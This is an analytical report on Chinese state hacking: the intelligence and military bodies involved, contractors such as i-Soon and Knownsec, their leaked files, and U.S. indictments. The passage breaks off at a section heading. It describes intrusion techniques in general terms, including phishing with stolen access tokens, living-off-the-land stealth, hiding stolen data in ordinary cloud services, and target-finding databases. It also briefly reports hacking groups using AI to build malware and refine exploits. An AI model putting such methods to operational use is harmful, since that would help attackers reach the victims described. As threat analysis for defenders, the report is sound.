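# Elite and ordinary operators in Chinese state hacking

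## Who hacks for the Chinese state, and what counts as skill

Chinese state hackers break into computer systems for China's intelligence services, police and armed forces. Most of their work is espionage, but some of it monitors dissidents abroad, and some secures access to power, transport and communications networks that could be useful in a war over Taiwan. The hackers range from army officers to employees of small private firms, and their skill varies. This variation matters to network defenders because an organisation that can keep out thousands of ordinary hackers may still be breached by a highly skilled one, or by an ordinary one using tools that a highly skilled hacker built.

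### The state bodies and the firms they hire

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence service. Chinese leaders created it in 1983 from the Communist Party's Investigation Department and the intelligence branches of the police, according to Kozy (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. Every province has a state security department that belongs to both the national system and the provincial government. Alex Joske, who wrote a book on MSS influence operations, told Kuo (2023), in *China's State Security Departments and Nationwide System*, that the vast majority of state security staff work in these regional agencies, which probably also run most foreign operations. Chavane (2024), in *A three-beat waltz*, a study for the security company Sekoia, estimates that they have roughly ten times as many staff as the central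 ministry.

Skill varies across the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Its regional agencies often hire locally, and Joske expects provinces with strong technical universities to have stronger hacking programmes. The agencies also organise the work differently. Chavane found that state security offices in Sichuan repeatedly hired real companies, which are plentiful in the provincial capital, Chengdu, while the Hubei department hid its operations behind front companies that did no business of their own.

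The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, mostly hacks dissidents, ethnic minorities and other people the Party regards as threats, at home and abroad. Analysts have tied very few hacking groups to it, yet its provincial and city bureaus were important customers of i-Soon, a contractor whose internal files leaked in 2024. Chavane suggests that security companies may track attacks on dissidents less closely, or may not consider the police as possible culprits.

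The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own hacking units, which it has reorganised twice in a decade. Reforms that began in 2015 gathered them into a Strategic Support Force. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved that body and placed a new Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, reconstructed the new force's structure from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and similar records. The force has five regional bases for technical reconnaissance, each roughly matched to a military theatre, and a separate Cyberspace Operations Base for offensive work. Before the 2015 reforms, PLA hackers had a reputation for noisy theft and moonlighting. Costello thinks centralisation likely helped make them more disciplined and technically better.

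All three bodies buy from contractors, private companies that sell intrusions, stolen data, tools or access. The MSS relies on them most visibly, though it also uses its own staff. Kozy, a former FBI employee, called the criminal contractors it uses "relatively uneven" in their capabilities and methods.

### Flaws, exploits and the people who find them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. For example, a login page might mishandle a malformed request and run any commands the sender hid in it. An exploit is working code, or a working method, that takes advantage of the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, but once an exploit exists, people who could never have found the flaw can run it.

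A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. The flaw loses much of its value to attackers once the maker issues a fix, but it remains useful because many organisations install fixes late.

Many recent Chinese intrusions have begun at edge devices, which are the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways between an organisation's network and the internet. An attacker can reach them from anywhere, and many keep poor logs and cannot run ordinary security software. According to Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023), more than 85% of the known zero-days that Chinese state groups had exploited since 2021 were in public-facing equipment, which includes edge devices, email security products and some server software.

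Many of the people in China who are best at finding such flaws are civilians. They work for technology and security companies, enter hacking contests, and report what they find to Apple, Google or Microsoft for payment and credit. The elite researchers are the few who repeatedly find flaws in widely used, well-defended products. Usually no clear evidence links them to an intrusion. *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) describes at least two ways the state can still obtain their findings. Since September 2021, regulations have required organisations doing business in China to report zero-days to the authorities within 48 hours. Companies also volunteer flaws to a national database that the MSS oversees, and those that submit more gain higher standing as partners. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) dates the wider effort to 2016, when China began turning East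 Asia's zero-day market into a source for its military and intelligence services.

An operator who receives a software flaw may still have to build a working exploit for it. Chavane, drawing on the i-Soon files, notes that the police do not share the flaws they collect equally among provinces, and suggests that some provinces may be less able to build an exploit from a mere proof of concept.

### Why a group name is not a team

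The threat groups named in reports on Chinese hacking, such as APT41, Salt Typhoon and UNC3886, are labels that analysts give to intrusions that look alike. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, first sorts observed activity into clusters. A cluster may later become a temporary group and, with more evidence, a named actor. Other companies have their own methods and names. MITRE warns in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers and their techniques, that one organisation's definition of a group may only partly overlap with another's. Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) describe the field, after twenty years of this work, as "fragmented and plagued with a multiplicity of catalogs".

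The confusion of names is more than a nuisance because a label may not match a single set of colleagues. Hafnium is Microsoft's old name for the group behind a wave of break-ins to Exchange email servers in 2021. In July 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against two men linked to the group, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, who worked for different Shanghai companies, both directed by the city's state security bureau, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hafnium Tied to Advanced Chinese Surveillance Tools*. Dakota Cary, who studied patents belonging to one of the firms, told The Record that it also seems to serve missions unconnected with Hafnium.

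"APT41 is highly skilled" therefore describes a set of intrusions, some of which may be the work of skilled people and some not. Chavane treats APT41 as a label for several clusters, and thinks Chinese groups in general are likely to mix state and private actors. By the same reasoning, the more than 50 active groups that Recorded Future counted in 2023 cannot be treated as 50 teams, let alone ranked by talent.

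### Four abilities that can come apart

"Skill" itself needs the same treatment. At least four abilities go into a successful intrusion, and different people can supply them.

One skill is finding new flaws, which takes long, patient study of a product. A person can be among the best in the world at it without ever accessing a victim's network.

Building tools is another skill. An intruder needs software to control infected machines, move data out and keep access after a reboot, and someone has to write it and keep changing it as defenders learn to recognise it. ShadowPad, a malware platform that appeared in 2015, shows how widely one developer's work can spread. Chavane attributes it to Tan Dailin, a hacker who started out in patriotic student circles, and reports that at least four groups used it for espionage and that state-sponsored groups stopped developing their own backdoors once they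 had it. Building tools is also starting to take less labour. Lawfare recently described a group called SilkParasite that used AI to speed up its malware development, so public exposure of its tools should set it back less than it once would have.

Another skill is staying unnoticed inside a network, which depends surprisingly little on clever malware. Wray (2024), in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, contrasted the PLA hackers of a decade earlier, whose custom-made programs ordinary antivirus software could easily catch, with Volt Typhoon, a group that relies on the administration tools already on the victim's machines, a technique security specialists call "living off the land". An operator (a person who carries out intrusions, as distinct from one who finds flaws or writes tools) can excel at this without writing any malware. The technique requires restraint and knowledge of how a real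 administrator behaves.

The last ability is planning against one chosen target. To get into a particular organisation, somebody has to work out which employee, supplier or forgotten server leads to what the operation is after, and find another route if the first fails. The planner may not be the hacker. Kozy described an intrusion into a European target in which MSS officers paid contractors to break in. The contractors used tools associated with the Russian criminal underground to spread through the victim's systems, then gave the officers direct access. It remained unclear what the officers wanted the access for.

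The Exchange break-ins illustrate this separation. Hafnium was using the exploit in January 2021. Several other groups soon had it too, some of them probably before Microsoft released its fix, and Kozy lists among them groups with suspected or known ties to both the MSS and the PLA. These groups may all have been skilled, but the exploit would have worked just as well for an unskilled operator, because the work of finding the flaw and making it usable was already done. The victim would still have recorded a break-in through a zero-day in a major product, and could have mistaken the exploit maker's skill for the operator's.

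Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, the China-aligned group Earth Krahang took a publicly available exploit for a WordPress add-on and used generative AI to improve it for large-scale automated scanning. The group had not found the flaw or written the original exploit, but the case doesn't show whether it could have.

RAND, an American research institute, uses a five-step scale of attackers that grades whole operations rather than individual hackers, because money and access matter as well as ability.

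### Fifty to one, or a few

The best-known figure on the subject comes from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, who told a congressional committee in April 2023 that if all the bureau's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. He was asking for money at the time, and The Record's *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’* reports the remark alongside a request for 192 new positions. Wray repeated the ratio in January 2024 while arguing against budget cuts, and put the FBI's cyber workforce at over 1,000. Together, these figures imply more than 50,000 Chinese hackers.

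Wray did not explain how the bureau arrived at the ratio or whom it counts as a hacker. The count may or may not include programmers at contractors, or translators who sort stolen email. Better public numbers are scarce. Even after reviewing the recruitment notices, Costello had difficulty finding specific figures for the PLA's forces. Lin (2026), in testimony more than two years later, still relied on Wray's January 2024 remarks to convey the scale of the threat. The ratio may well be roughly right. It helps indicate how many intrusions China can attempt at once, but not how many of those people could get into a well-defended network.

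Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thinks the number of hackers matters less than China's dependence on a small pool of elite civilian researchers, who find the security flaws that its many operators then use. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) divides Chinese hackers "roughly" into prominent researchers, who do well in contests and report flaws to Western companies, and government contractors, who stay out of public view and carry out the intrusions. Security agencies collect flaws from the researchers and pass them through provincial branches to the contractors. This keeps the researchers at a distance from the crime, and some may not know how their work is used.

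This is best taken as a hypothesis. Benincasa says the pipeline is a prevalent model but not necessarily the only one. He writes that contracted hackers' rare appearances in contests and bug-reporting programmes could indicate lower proficiency against Apple, Google and Microsoft products, but he calls the evidence for this "rather thin". It is thin because even talented hackers have good reason to stay out of public view if they break into foreign ministries for a living.

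If the hypothesis is right, contractors should be short of good zero-days and keen to get them from others. Star researchers should seldom be among the people charged with intrusions, and several groups should often get the same new exploit at about the same time. Evidence that contractors regularly found serious flaws themselves, or that researchers also ran operations, would count against the hypothesis.

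Its largest gap is people the state employs directly, since its two groups, civilians and contractors, leave out uniformed PLA operators and the MSS's own technical staff. These people may not depend on outsiders for their exploits. Costello identifies research units within the Cyberspace Operations Base that look for vulnerabilities, break encryption and develop ways around security products, and Joske mentions a large MSS research unit in Jiangsu. A military team could therefore have all four abilities without help from contest winners. Outsiders cannot say with confidence how good such teams are. Chavane notes that intrusions attributed to the PLA have declined since the 2015 reform. Her possible explanations include that PLA units have become too discreet to catch, that they concentrate on defence bodies and senior officials, who seldom announce that they have been hacked, and that the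 army has narrowed its targets and left much of the world to the MSS.

Every source of evidence has similar blind spots. Leaked files come from the few firms that have had leaks. Indictments name people whom American investigators identified and prosecutors chose to charge. Contest results and bug reports cover researchers who wanted credit, while incident reports describe intrusions that somebody noticed and was willing to discuss. AI companies' records cover only the attackers they caught using their models. An excellent operator at a PLA base who was never caught and never entered a contest would appear in none of these sources.

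## What leaked company files show about contractors

On 16 February 2024 someone posted several hundred internal files from the contractor i-Soon, also known as Anxun, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Until then outsiders had judged such firms mainly by the traces they left in victims' networks. Now they could also read i-Soon's price lists, brochures and employees' complaints about pay. In November 2025 files from a second company, Knownsec, appeared. Western security researchers already knew Knownsec for its search engine for internet-connected devices.

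### The i-Soon files and the threat groups behind them

KELA's *I-Soon Leak Exposes Chinese Cyber Espionage* (2024) counted 577 files in the i-Soon leak, some of them duplicates. They include 37 records of conversations among employees and managers from 2020 to 2022, lists of staff with roles and salaries, product manuals, a ledger of 120 contracts, lists of organisations the company had supposedly breached, and call logs that appear to come from Kazakh telephone companies. Kwiatkowski (2024), in *A deep dive into the I-Soon leak*, regretted that the leak contained no source code, which would have let analysts examine the tools directly.

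SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, written soon after the files appeared, treated their authenticity as undecided, but two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files had got out. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2024) expresses high confidence that the leak is authentic, because ESET could corroborate enough of the documents from its own work. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* mentions that somebody could still have removed or altered individual files, but reports no evidence of it.

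Server addresses in the chats gave analysts some of their best links to known attacks. In June 2022 an i-Soon employee asked a colleague for access to a machine, and the colleague sent a login. ESET had already found that server while investigating attacks on gambling companies in Southeast Asia, but could not tie the attacks to any known group. It now attributes them to i-Soon with medium confidence. The files also contained evidence of a likely motive. Gambling is illegal in China, and i-Soon sold the police a database called Falcon for investigating gamblers, which needed data from gambling websites.

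Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) connects i-Soon to three threat groups through shared servers, website registrations and its employees' histories. RedHotel broke into government and corporate networks around the world, RedAlpha ran fake login pages to collect passwords, and POISON CARP attacked Tibetans' mobile phones. Recorded Future now thinks the three were probably teams within one company, though analysts had treated them as separate operations because their methods differed so much. According to The Record, the FBI also ties i-Soon to RedHotel.

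Some of the victims match too. One leaked list records data taken from Nepal Telecom in May 2021. That same month, Recorded Future saw what was probably stolen data flowing from Nepal Telecom's network to a RedHotel server. This is better evidence than anything in a brochure, because Recorded Future had no interest in making i-Soon look good.

Recorded Future had already rated RedHotel one of the most prominent Chinese state hacking groups because it was constantly active and attacked targets worldwide, neither of which requires unusual talent. The company that analysts found behind the group was small and, in several respects, fairly ordinary.

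### Staff, wages and prices

Counts of i-Soon's staff vary. Kwiatkowski found 72 employees in registration documents and put the total at about 100 when the files leaked. Recorded Future cites an internal table that lists 159 employees, 122 of whom worked in Chengdu, including all the technical staff. The figures may come from different dates or cover different subsidiaries.

Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, published four reports on the files. The first part of the BfV's *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024) describes a sales presentation that advertised hacking teams totalling more than 70 people. These were three "penetration teams" to break in, a support team for technical problems, and a security research team, which the BfV thinks probably studied targets in advance. If the figure of 70 and the staff total of 159 are both right, a little under half of employees worked in the hacking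 teams. The rest included salespeople, accountants and the staff of a confidentiality office.

i-Soon's employees were not well paid. Kwiatkowski tentatively puts average pay at 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month, or roughly €600 to €1,000 at the exchange rate he uses. The BfV found that wages were low and stagnant, and that managers struggled to find qualified people. Yet i-Soon held hacking competitions to spot recruits and ran its own college. According to the second BfV report, the college trained more than 3,000 students a year, some of them from police and other state bodies. Evidently many people had taken a course in hacking, but good hackers willing to work for i-Soon's wages were harder to find.

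Most of i-Soon's customers were provincial or local police, according to both KELA and an AFP report carried by Mizzima (2024). The contract ledger also has headings for state security, the military and other companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, which charges several i-Soon employees, alleges that the firm worked with at least 43 MSS and police bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. These bureaus sometimes acted independently of one another, so i-Soon could sell similar things to many of them. In one chat that HarfangLab reproduces, an employee complains about dealing with public customers and hopes for assignments unrelated to the police.

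One document lists what the company earned from particular victims. Data from Vietnam's economy ministry brought in $55,000, and SentinelOne reports that data from other ministries brought in less. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a hacked email inbox sold for about $10,000 to $75,000, and analysing its contents cost extra. Customers who wanted to do their own hacking could choose from 22 products priced from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (about €3,500 to €103,000), according to the fourth BfV report.

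These sums are small for a government buying a foreign ministry's private papers, though the Vietnamese data sold for roughly four years of an employee's wages at the upper end of Kwiatkowski's estimate. The sums also do not account for the company's reported income. Prosecutors say i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars in or around 2021, but 120 contracts at $55,000 each would have totaled only $6.6 million over the ledger's span of about two years. Either the ledger is incomplete, or much of the money came from larger contracts, perhaps for software and training.

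### From a client's request to the delivered data

A job usually began with a list of targets from a client. According to the BfV's reconstruction from an i-Soon presentation, staff first agreed on the aim with the client. If the target was valuable and well secured, they gathered inside knowledge, such as its security standards, and drew up a preliminary plan. The company then assembled a suitable team, which chose its tools or had new ones written. Once inside, the intruders took the agreed data and looked for anything else of value. Afterwards i-Soon gave the client technical help and further support with the case.

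The presentation is advertising, but the contract books and target lists broadly match its claims. The contracts have innocuous titles. According to a note in the ledger, one "Network Technology Service Contract" was for acquiring email accounts.

Contractors usually got in by phishing, which means tricking someone into opening malicious software or typing a password into a fake page. One i-Soon manual recommended building trust with the victim first, and HarfangLab infers that the harmful link came only after a long conversation. The firm's written rules for staff, quoted in the indictment, began by banning them from sending the same message to a batch of people, since repeated messages are easier to spot. For Outlook accounts, a program generated the link. If the victim fell for it, the program obtained an access token, which the mail service accepts in place of a new login, and kept copying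 the victim's mail.

Managers tracked each operation in a spreadsheet. The third BfV report describes its ten columns, which include the target's country and name, the kind of data, the size and date of the sample, the means of access and the level of control the intruders had gained. The client received the sample first. If the client approved it, i-Soon handed over the complete data set. If not, i-Soon went to get other data.

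For one Kazakh telecommunications company, the sample alone was 820 gigabytes. The offer also covered full control of the internal network, including the file and antivirus servers, and the ability to look up customers' call records in real time. A police or intelligence officer could use such records to find out whom a person had called, for how long and from where.

In many jobs, i-Soon broke into a network before it had a buyer, guessing that somebody would pay for the contents. It then extracted a few documents and offered them around. HarfangLab found hints that it also kept hidden access to some networks in case a buyer turned up later. These guesses could be wrong. The BfV describes a chat about clients who had seen an excerpt of information about NATO's secretary general and shown no interest.

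Some of what i-Soon sold did not come from its own hacking. The BfV also found staff discussing the rising price of login details for FBI networks, apparently on the black market. If a client got useful access this way, it relied on the skill of the unknown thief who had stolen the login details.

i-Soon managed its operators with elaborate software called the "Integrated Combat Platform," which assigned tasks, logged which tools each operator downloaded, and scored completed work so that managers could evaluate their staff. HarfangLab found it odd that a company free to pick its own foreign victims gave its employees tools apparently built for micromanagement. The supervision had limits, though. Krebs on Security describes an employee who proudly told his boss that they had hacked a university on the latest target list, then learned that the university was not on it.

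### Evidence of poor work

i-Soon's own salespeople supplied some of the criticism. In feedback that Kwiatkowski summarises, they complained that products did not get enough updates, that customers were unhappy with the quality of what they received, and that the sales process was disorganised. The founders' chats return repeatedly to flagging sales. Staff also admitted, according to Mizzima, that they had lost access to some of the data they had seized from government agencies in Myanmar and South Korea. A customer who wants to read a ministry's mail every week will not think much of a supplier who keeps getting locked out.

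The tools were mostly unremarkable. The "Automated Penetration Testing Platform", which may have been the flagship product, scanned machines for open services, tried known attacks and guessed passwords. HarfangLab concluded, with medium to high confidence, that it was built on free programs widely used by security testers, with a simpler interface. A router advertised in the brochure as making its user untraceable probably just sent the traffic through Tor, a free anonymity network. The firm appears to have been selling easier versions of free tools to police and soldiers who could not comfortably use the originals.

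The contractor i-Soon sometimes had no product of its own to sell. When a customer in the city of Wuxi wanted malware for Linux, the operating system that many servers run, someone messaged i-Soon's chief executive, Wu Haibo, to say that the company had none. They then discussed whose malware they could use.

The firm did have access to at least one good tool, ShadowPad, a malware platform that many Chinese groups share. ESET describes i-Soon as a reseller of it. HarfangLab wondered whether i-Soon might be its origin, but that is hard to reconcile with Chavane's attribution of the malware to Tan Dailin. More narrowly, Recorded Future says i-Soon was probably an original developer of ScatterBee, a wrapper that disguises ShadowPad from analysts. If so, somebody at the company could do real development work, though ShadowPad itself still came from elsewhere.

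The largest gap was in vulnerabilities. According to the indictment, i-Soon advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", but HarfangLab found almost no exploits in the product catalogue and concluded that the firm had no capacity to develop them. This is consistent with i-Soon ranking in the lowest tier of companies that supply vulnerabilities to the national database, and with its managers hoping to get exploits from a hacking contest.

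KELA is a little more generous and thinks the chats indicate that i-Soon was constantly looking for zero-days to exploit, but the examples are not very impressive. In December 2021 an employee shared a news article about a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, and asked whether a colleague had an exploit. The colleague knew only of a proof of concept. Another employee, asked about a flaw in Juniper firewalls, replied "Should have." The company may have had an exploit for that flaw, but nothing in the exchange suggests that its staff discovered the flaw.

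i-Soon's own security was poor as well. Staff discussed targets by name in a commercial messaging app. They attacked victims with the same malware they sold to customers, so that a defender who learned to recognise one customer's intrusion had a head start on all the others. Analysts who specialised in China were discussing the company before anybody leaked its files.

The BfV was more impressed by i-Soon than HarfangLab was. Its reports describe a highly specialised and professional process and "potent" tools. The two assessments partly concern different things, since a firm can organise its work well and still use commonplace methods. The BfV also relied heavily on the company's presentation and product descriptions, which naturally make i-Soon sound formidable. It concedes that its view of the technical level of the firm and the industry rests on assumption.

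### A long list of victims

Despite its faults, i-Soon got into many networks. HarfangLab called its methods crude but its operational success dazzling. SentinelOne counted at least 14 governments among its apparent victims, along with universities and pro-democracy organisations in Hong Kong. Recorded Future found victims in at least 22 countries. The BfV analysed 78 entries in the company's list of operations and found that over 40% were government institutions and almost a quarter were telecommunications providers.

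Not every name on the lists is a victim. SentinelOne included NATO among the compromised organisations, but Recorded Future considers the references to NATO, Britain and the United States ambiguous. The many British organisations listed, including the Treasury and the think tank Chatham House, may have been only prospective targets. One entry carries a note that another contractor had already taken the Foreign Office. The evidence for the Asian victims is stronger. Recorded Future had independently seen a mail server at Cambodia's finance ministry communicating with RedHotel in June 2022, and similar traffic from Turkey's national research council.

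The firm had few exploits and many borrowed tools, and the simplest explanation for its success is that most of its victims were not hard to get into. Phishing works only if somebody hands over a password and the password is enough to log in, or if somebody runs a malicious file and nothing stops it. The intruders also had to go unnoticed while they copied hundreds of gigabytes, and the BfV found that the compromises often lasted a long time. A ministry that required a second proof of identity at login and watched for large outgoing transfers would have been harder to steal from.

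U.S. prosecutors allege that in October 2017 i-Soon employees sent phishing emails to more than a hundred accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, without success. In May 2018 Liang Guodong, by then a former employee, tried about 63 accounts at the Commerce Department and its trade agency. He also failed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity. Two failures are too few to establish a pattern, and i-Soon sold software that it said could sometimes get around such checks. They are still useful evidence because the list of victims records the successes and leaves out most of the attempts.

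Weak defences probably do not fully explain i-Soon's intrusions. Getting from one employee's password to a telephone company's antivirus servers takes patience and a fair knowledge of how corporate networks are connected. Finding the call records and setting up a real-time search of them takes more. Some of i-Soon's operators may therefore have been good at moving around inside a network, even though the company was bad at finding software flaws. This roughly fits Benincasa's division between researchers and contractors.

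The shortage of confirmed victims in NATO countries is harder to interpret. i-Soon may have been unable to break into networks there. But its customers were mostly provincial police with regional responsibilities, and HarfangLab thinks NATO countries other than Britain did not interest them much.

Many of i-Soon's products were for sorting stolen data, which suggests that its customers wanted help with this. One platform searched captured mailboxes for words such as "password", and i-Soon advertised that it used deep learning to classify messages and work out how the people in them were connected. HarfangLab infers that there was little demand for custom break-in software, or that others already met it, and that the main difficulty for i-Soon and its customers was handling the data they had already stolen. This is not reassuring for an organisation with ordinary defences, because it means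 that contractors could manage without better exploits.

### Knownsec, a different sort of contractor

Knownsec is a Beijing security company that sells vulnerability assessments and defensive products. It is well regarded in China for its "white-hat" researchers, who look for flaws in order to fix them. In early November 2025, someone uploaded more than 12,000 of its internal documents to GitHub, but they disappeared before many people got copies. Citing two analysts who had copies, Cimpanu (2025) reported in *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* that the newest documents dated from 2023.

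The most detailed technical account, DomainTools' *The KnownSec Leak* (2026), relies on a much smaller sample of images of 65 documents, which one recipient uploaded elsewhere. The documents include organisation charts, product manuals and project sheets, and name 22 employees. According to DomainTools, KnownSec's research team, 404 Lab, does offensive research and develops exploits, while other departments turn the results into stable products, collect data and adapt the technology for the military. i-Soon seems to have had no comparable research operation.

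Two of the main products are for finding targets. ZoomEye, the company's public search engine, scans the entire IPv4 range of internet addresses. It can recognise more than 40,000 kinds of hardware and software and refreshes its records every seven to ten days. A second, private database adds the owners' identities. According to the documents, it covers 24,241 organisations and nearly 379 million internet addresses, sorted by sector and region.

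Suppose somebody discovers a flaw in a certain make of firewall. An operator with both databases can search for the power companies and ministries in Taiwan that have that firewall exposed to the internet, and get a list within minutes. Years ago this would have taken a patient team, but with the databases an operator needs very little skill to do it.

DomainTools gives examples from Taiwan, including firewalls at two financial companies and a service belonging to the national electricity company, and calls such entries targets ready for exploitation. That description is stronger than the evidence allows, because an entry shows only that Knownsec knew a device was there and what it was. Legitimate Western search engines hold plenty of similar information, which can be compiled without breaking into anything.

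Other products are for use during an attack. GhostX steals passwords saved in browsers, records keystrokes and redirects traffic. Un-Mail plants a script in a webmail page to take over the victim's session, then copies the whole mailbox. Passive Radar maps an organisation's internal network from traffic that someone has already captured, so it does not help an attacker break in. DomainTools describes these products as a complete production line for espionage. The manuals support the claim that Knownsec offered a product for most stages of an attack, but they do not establish how well the products worked or how often anyone used them together against a real victim.

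The reports on the larger collection are more restrained. Cimpanu cites an analyst called NetAskari, who thinks the supposed cyber weapons look like the remote-control and data-extraction tools that police forces around the world buy. The most striking document is a spreadsheet listing 80 entities from which Knownsec had collected data. The data reportedly includes 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records, 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road-planning data and three terabytes of call records from the South Korean operator LG U-Plus. Cimpanu thinks Knownsec took at least some of it from servers that their owners had left open, which would have taken diligence but not much skill.

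Overall, he judges the leak "rather benign" beside i-Soon's. This is fair as far as known intrusions go. The i-Soon files tied a company to particular break-ins, some of which outsiders had watched happen, while the Knownsec material published so far is mostly about products, maps and collected data. What the firm might be capable of is more worrying. DomainTools lists police bureaus, defence research institutes and probably the MSS among its clients, and *The KnownSec Files* (Costello, 2026) describes a subsidiary with links to PLA cyber units. A company with capable researchers and customers like these could supply exploits to people who could never find them themselves. The 65 documents do not show whether it did, or how good the exploits were.

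Some contractors, such as Knownsec, employ researchers, which complicates the picture of contractors as people who can break into systems but cannot do research. Neither of the two leaks shows a firm that does both well.

### How far to trust the files, and whether i-Soon is typical

i-Soon exaggerated to sell its products. Its staff chats contradict the brochures on some of the points that matter most for judging skill, such as the zero-day arsenal and the Linux malware. HarfangLab also thinks the firm oversold a system for steering opinion on Twitter, which could hijack individual accounts but couldn't run large numbers of fake ones. The claims about victims have held up better, since i-Soon's lists often matched outside analysts' own records of intrusions where those existed. It seems reasonable to believe much of what the company wrote about whom it hacked, but to be more skeptical of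 its claims about how sophisticated its products were.

The leaked i-Soon chats overrepresent complaints, because employees rarely message one another to say that a delivery went smoothly and the pay is fine. The chats are also only a selection, and whoever chose them seems to have had a grudge. A note posted with the files accused i-Soon of being unreliable and of "scamming" state agencies. SentinelOne thought the documents seemed chosen to embarrass the company.

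Nobody has established who leaked the i-Soon files. Two China specialists who spoke to Krebs on Security, Mei Danowski and Dakota Cary, suspected a disgruntled employee. HarfangLab's analyst favored a foreign hacking group but admitted that he had no facts to support this. John Hultquist of Google's Mandiant division, quoted in PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*, said the leaker could be a rival intelligence service, an insider or a competing contractor. Any of them might have wanted to make i-Soon look bad, and an insider or a competitor would have had a particular reason to leave out evidence of good work.

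The leak may therefore exaggerate the company's low morale. The lack of exploits is harder to explain by the leaker's choice of files, because several kinds of document show it. The catalogue barely mentions exploits, managers talk about getting them from others, and the company's official rank as a supplier of vulnerabilities was low. A hostile leaker could have withheld the files of a brilliant research team, but the team's work would probably still appear on the firm's price list.

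A more serious problem is that contractors whose files leak are not a random sample. A firm with careless security and unhappy staff is more likely to lose its files, and a firm that protects its own secrets well is probably also careful in its intrusions. The best contractors may therefore be the least likely to have their files posted on GitHub. Knownsec's leak shows that a respected company can lose its files too, but two cases are too few to measure the bias.

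Within those limits, i-Soon does not look like an outlier at the bottom of the industry. In 2021 Sichuan's government named it one of the top 30 information security companies, according to Krebs on Security, and it held the highest secrecy clearance open to a privately owned firm. It also bid alongside Chengdu 404, the company that American prosecutors link to APT41, bought a data-analysis tool from it, and agreed with it not to poach staff. The BfV thinks its findings from the files are "likely to be transferable" to other companies in the industry.

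i-Soon does not appear to have been one of the top contractors. Some employees hoped to leave for Qi An Xin, a Chinese security company, and the best of them presumably had the best chance of moving there. A competitor had already "taken" the British Foreign Office, one of the more ambitious targets on i-Soon's list. The BfV describes i-Soon as medium-sized, and Recorded Future calls it a relatively small company in an extensive network of contractors.

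The files probably give a fair picture of contractors that depend on police contracts and compete on price. There seem to be many of these, and they may do a large share of the hacking of victims in Asia. i-Soon is a poor guide to specialist firms that sell a few expensive exploits, if those firms keep better secrets, and it reveals almost nothing about the hackers whom the MSS and the PLA employ directly.

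i-Soon's people kept operating in the days after the leak. Recorded Future observed RedAlpha registering another web address for a fake Outlook login page on 27 February 2024, eleven days after the files came out. According to the BfV, the Chinese government responded to the leak by making data about government contracts a state secret. This will make it riskier for anyone in China to publish similar records.

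## What indictments and sanctions show about the people and firms involved

American prosecutors have been naming alleged Chinese state hackers since at least 2014. Their indictments describe who employed the hackers, who gave them orders and sometimes what they wrote to one another. An indictment is a formal accusation, which a grand jury approves without hearing from the defence. The Treasury can also impose sanctions without a trial. Sanctions freeze a person's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with him.

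Courts have tested very little of what the indictments and sanctions allege, because most of the defendants are in China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, said Chinese hackers rarely come before an American court, as Xu Zewei did in April 2026. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, reported that the Chinese embassy denied the charges announced in March 2025. The claims below are therefore allegations, though some are very detailed.

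### Army officers and a front company

The 2014 case concerned five officers of Unit 61398, part of the PLA's Third Department. According to the Justice Department summary in Fox Business' *Full Text*, three of them broke into American organisations or tried to, while the other two managed hacking infrastructure such as domain accounts. The targets included the nuclear company Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and a steelworkers' union.

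The case is a poor guide to the PLA today because it predates the 2015 reforms. Kozy argued in 2022 that MSS operations had in many ways surpassed the PLA's older "smash-and-grab" intrusions.

In the 2021 case against the group known as APT40, by contrast, three officers of the Hainan State Security Department managed hackers and linguists through front companies, according to the Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. Staff at a university in Hainan helped run one of these companies, Hainan Xiandun, which has since disbanded. They handled its payroll and benefits and provided a mailing address. Universities in Hainan and elsewhere also helped the officers find recruits, some of whom went on to steal from foreign universities.

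The fourth defendant, Wu Shurong, worked at Hainan Xiandun. Prosecutors allege that he wrote malware, hacked foreign governments, companies and universities, and supervised other hackers. These alleged tasks are often divided among several people, so his case suggests that toolmakers and operators are not always separate groups.

The group broke in by fairly ordinary means, and the announcement mentions no zero-days. It sent phishing emails, backed by fake online profiles and web addresses resembling those of real companies, and used hijacked accounts to phish other people in the same organisation. It put more care into hiding. It hid stolen data inside other files on GitHub, and sent data to Dropbox so that the traffic looked like an employee using a normal service. These methods were enough to reach dozens of victims in 12 countries between 2011 and 2018, including research institutes working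 on Ebola and MERS.

Wuhan Xiao Rui Zhi, one of the Hubei department's fronts, dates from 2010, according to SentinelOne's *China's Covert Capabilities* (2025). Prosecutors accused seven members of another group, APT31, of working for the MSS, according to the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*. The Treasury sanctioned two of them the same day.

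### Chengdu 404 had good tools and used cheap ones too

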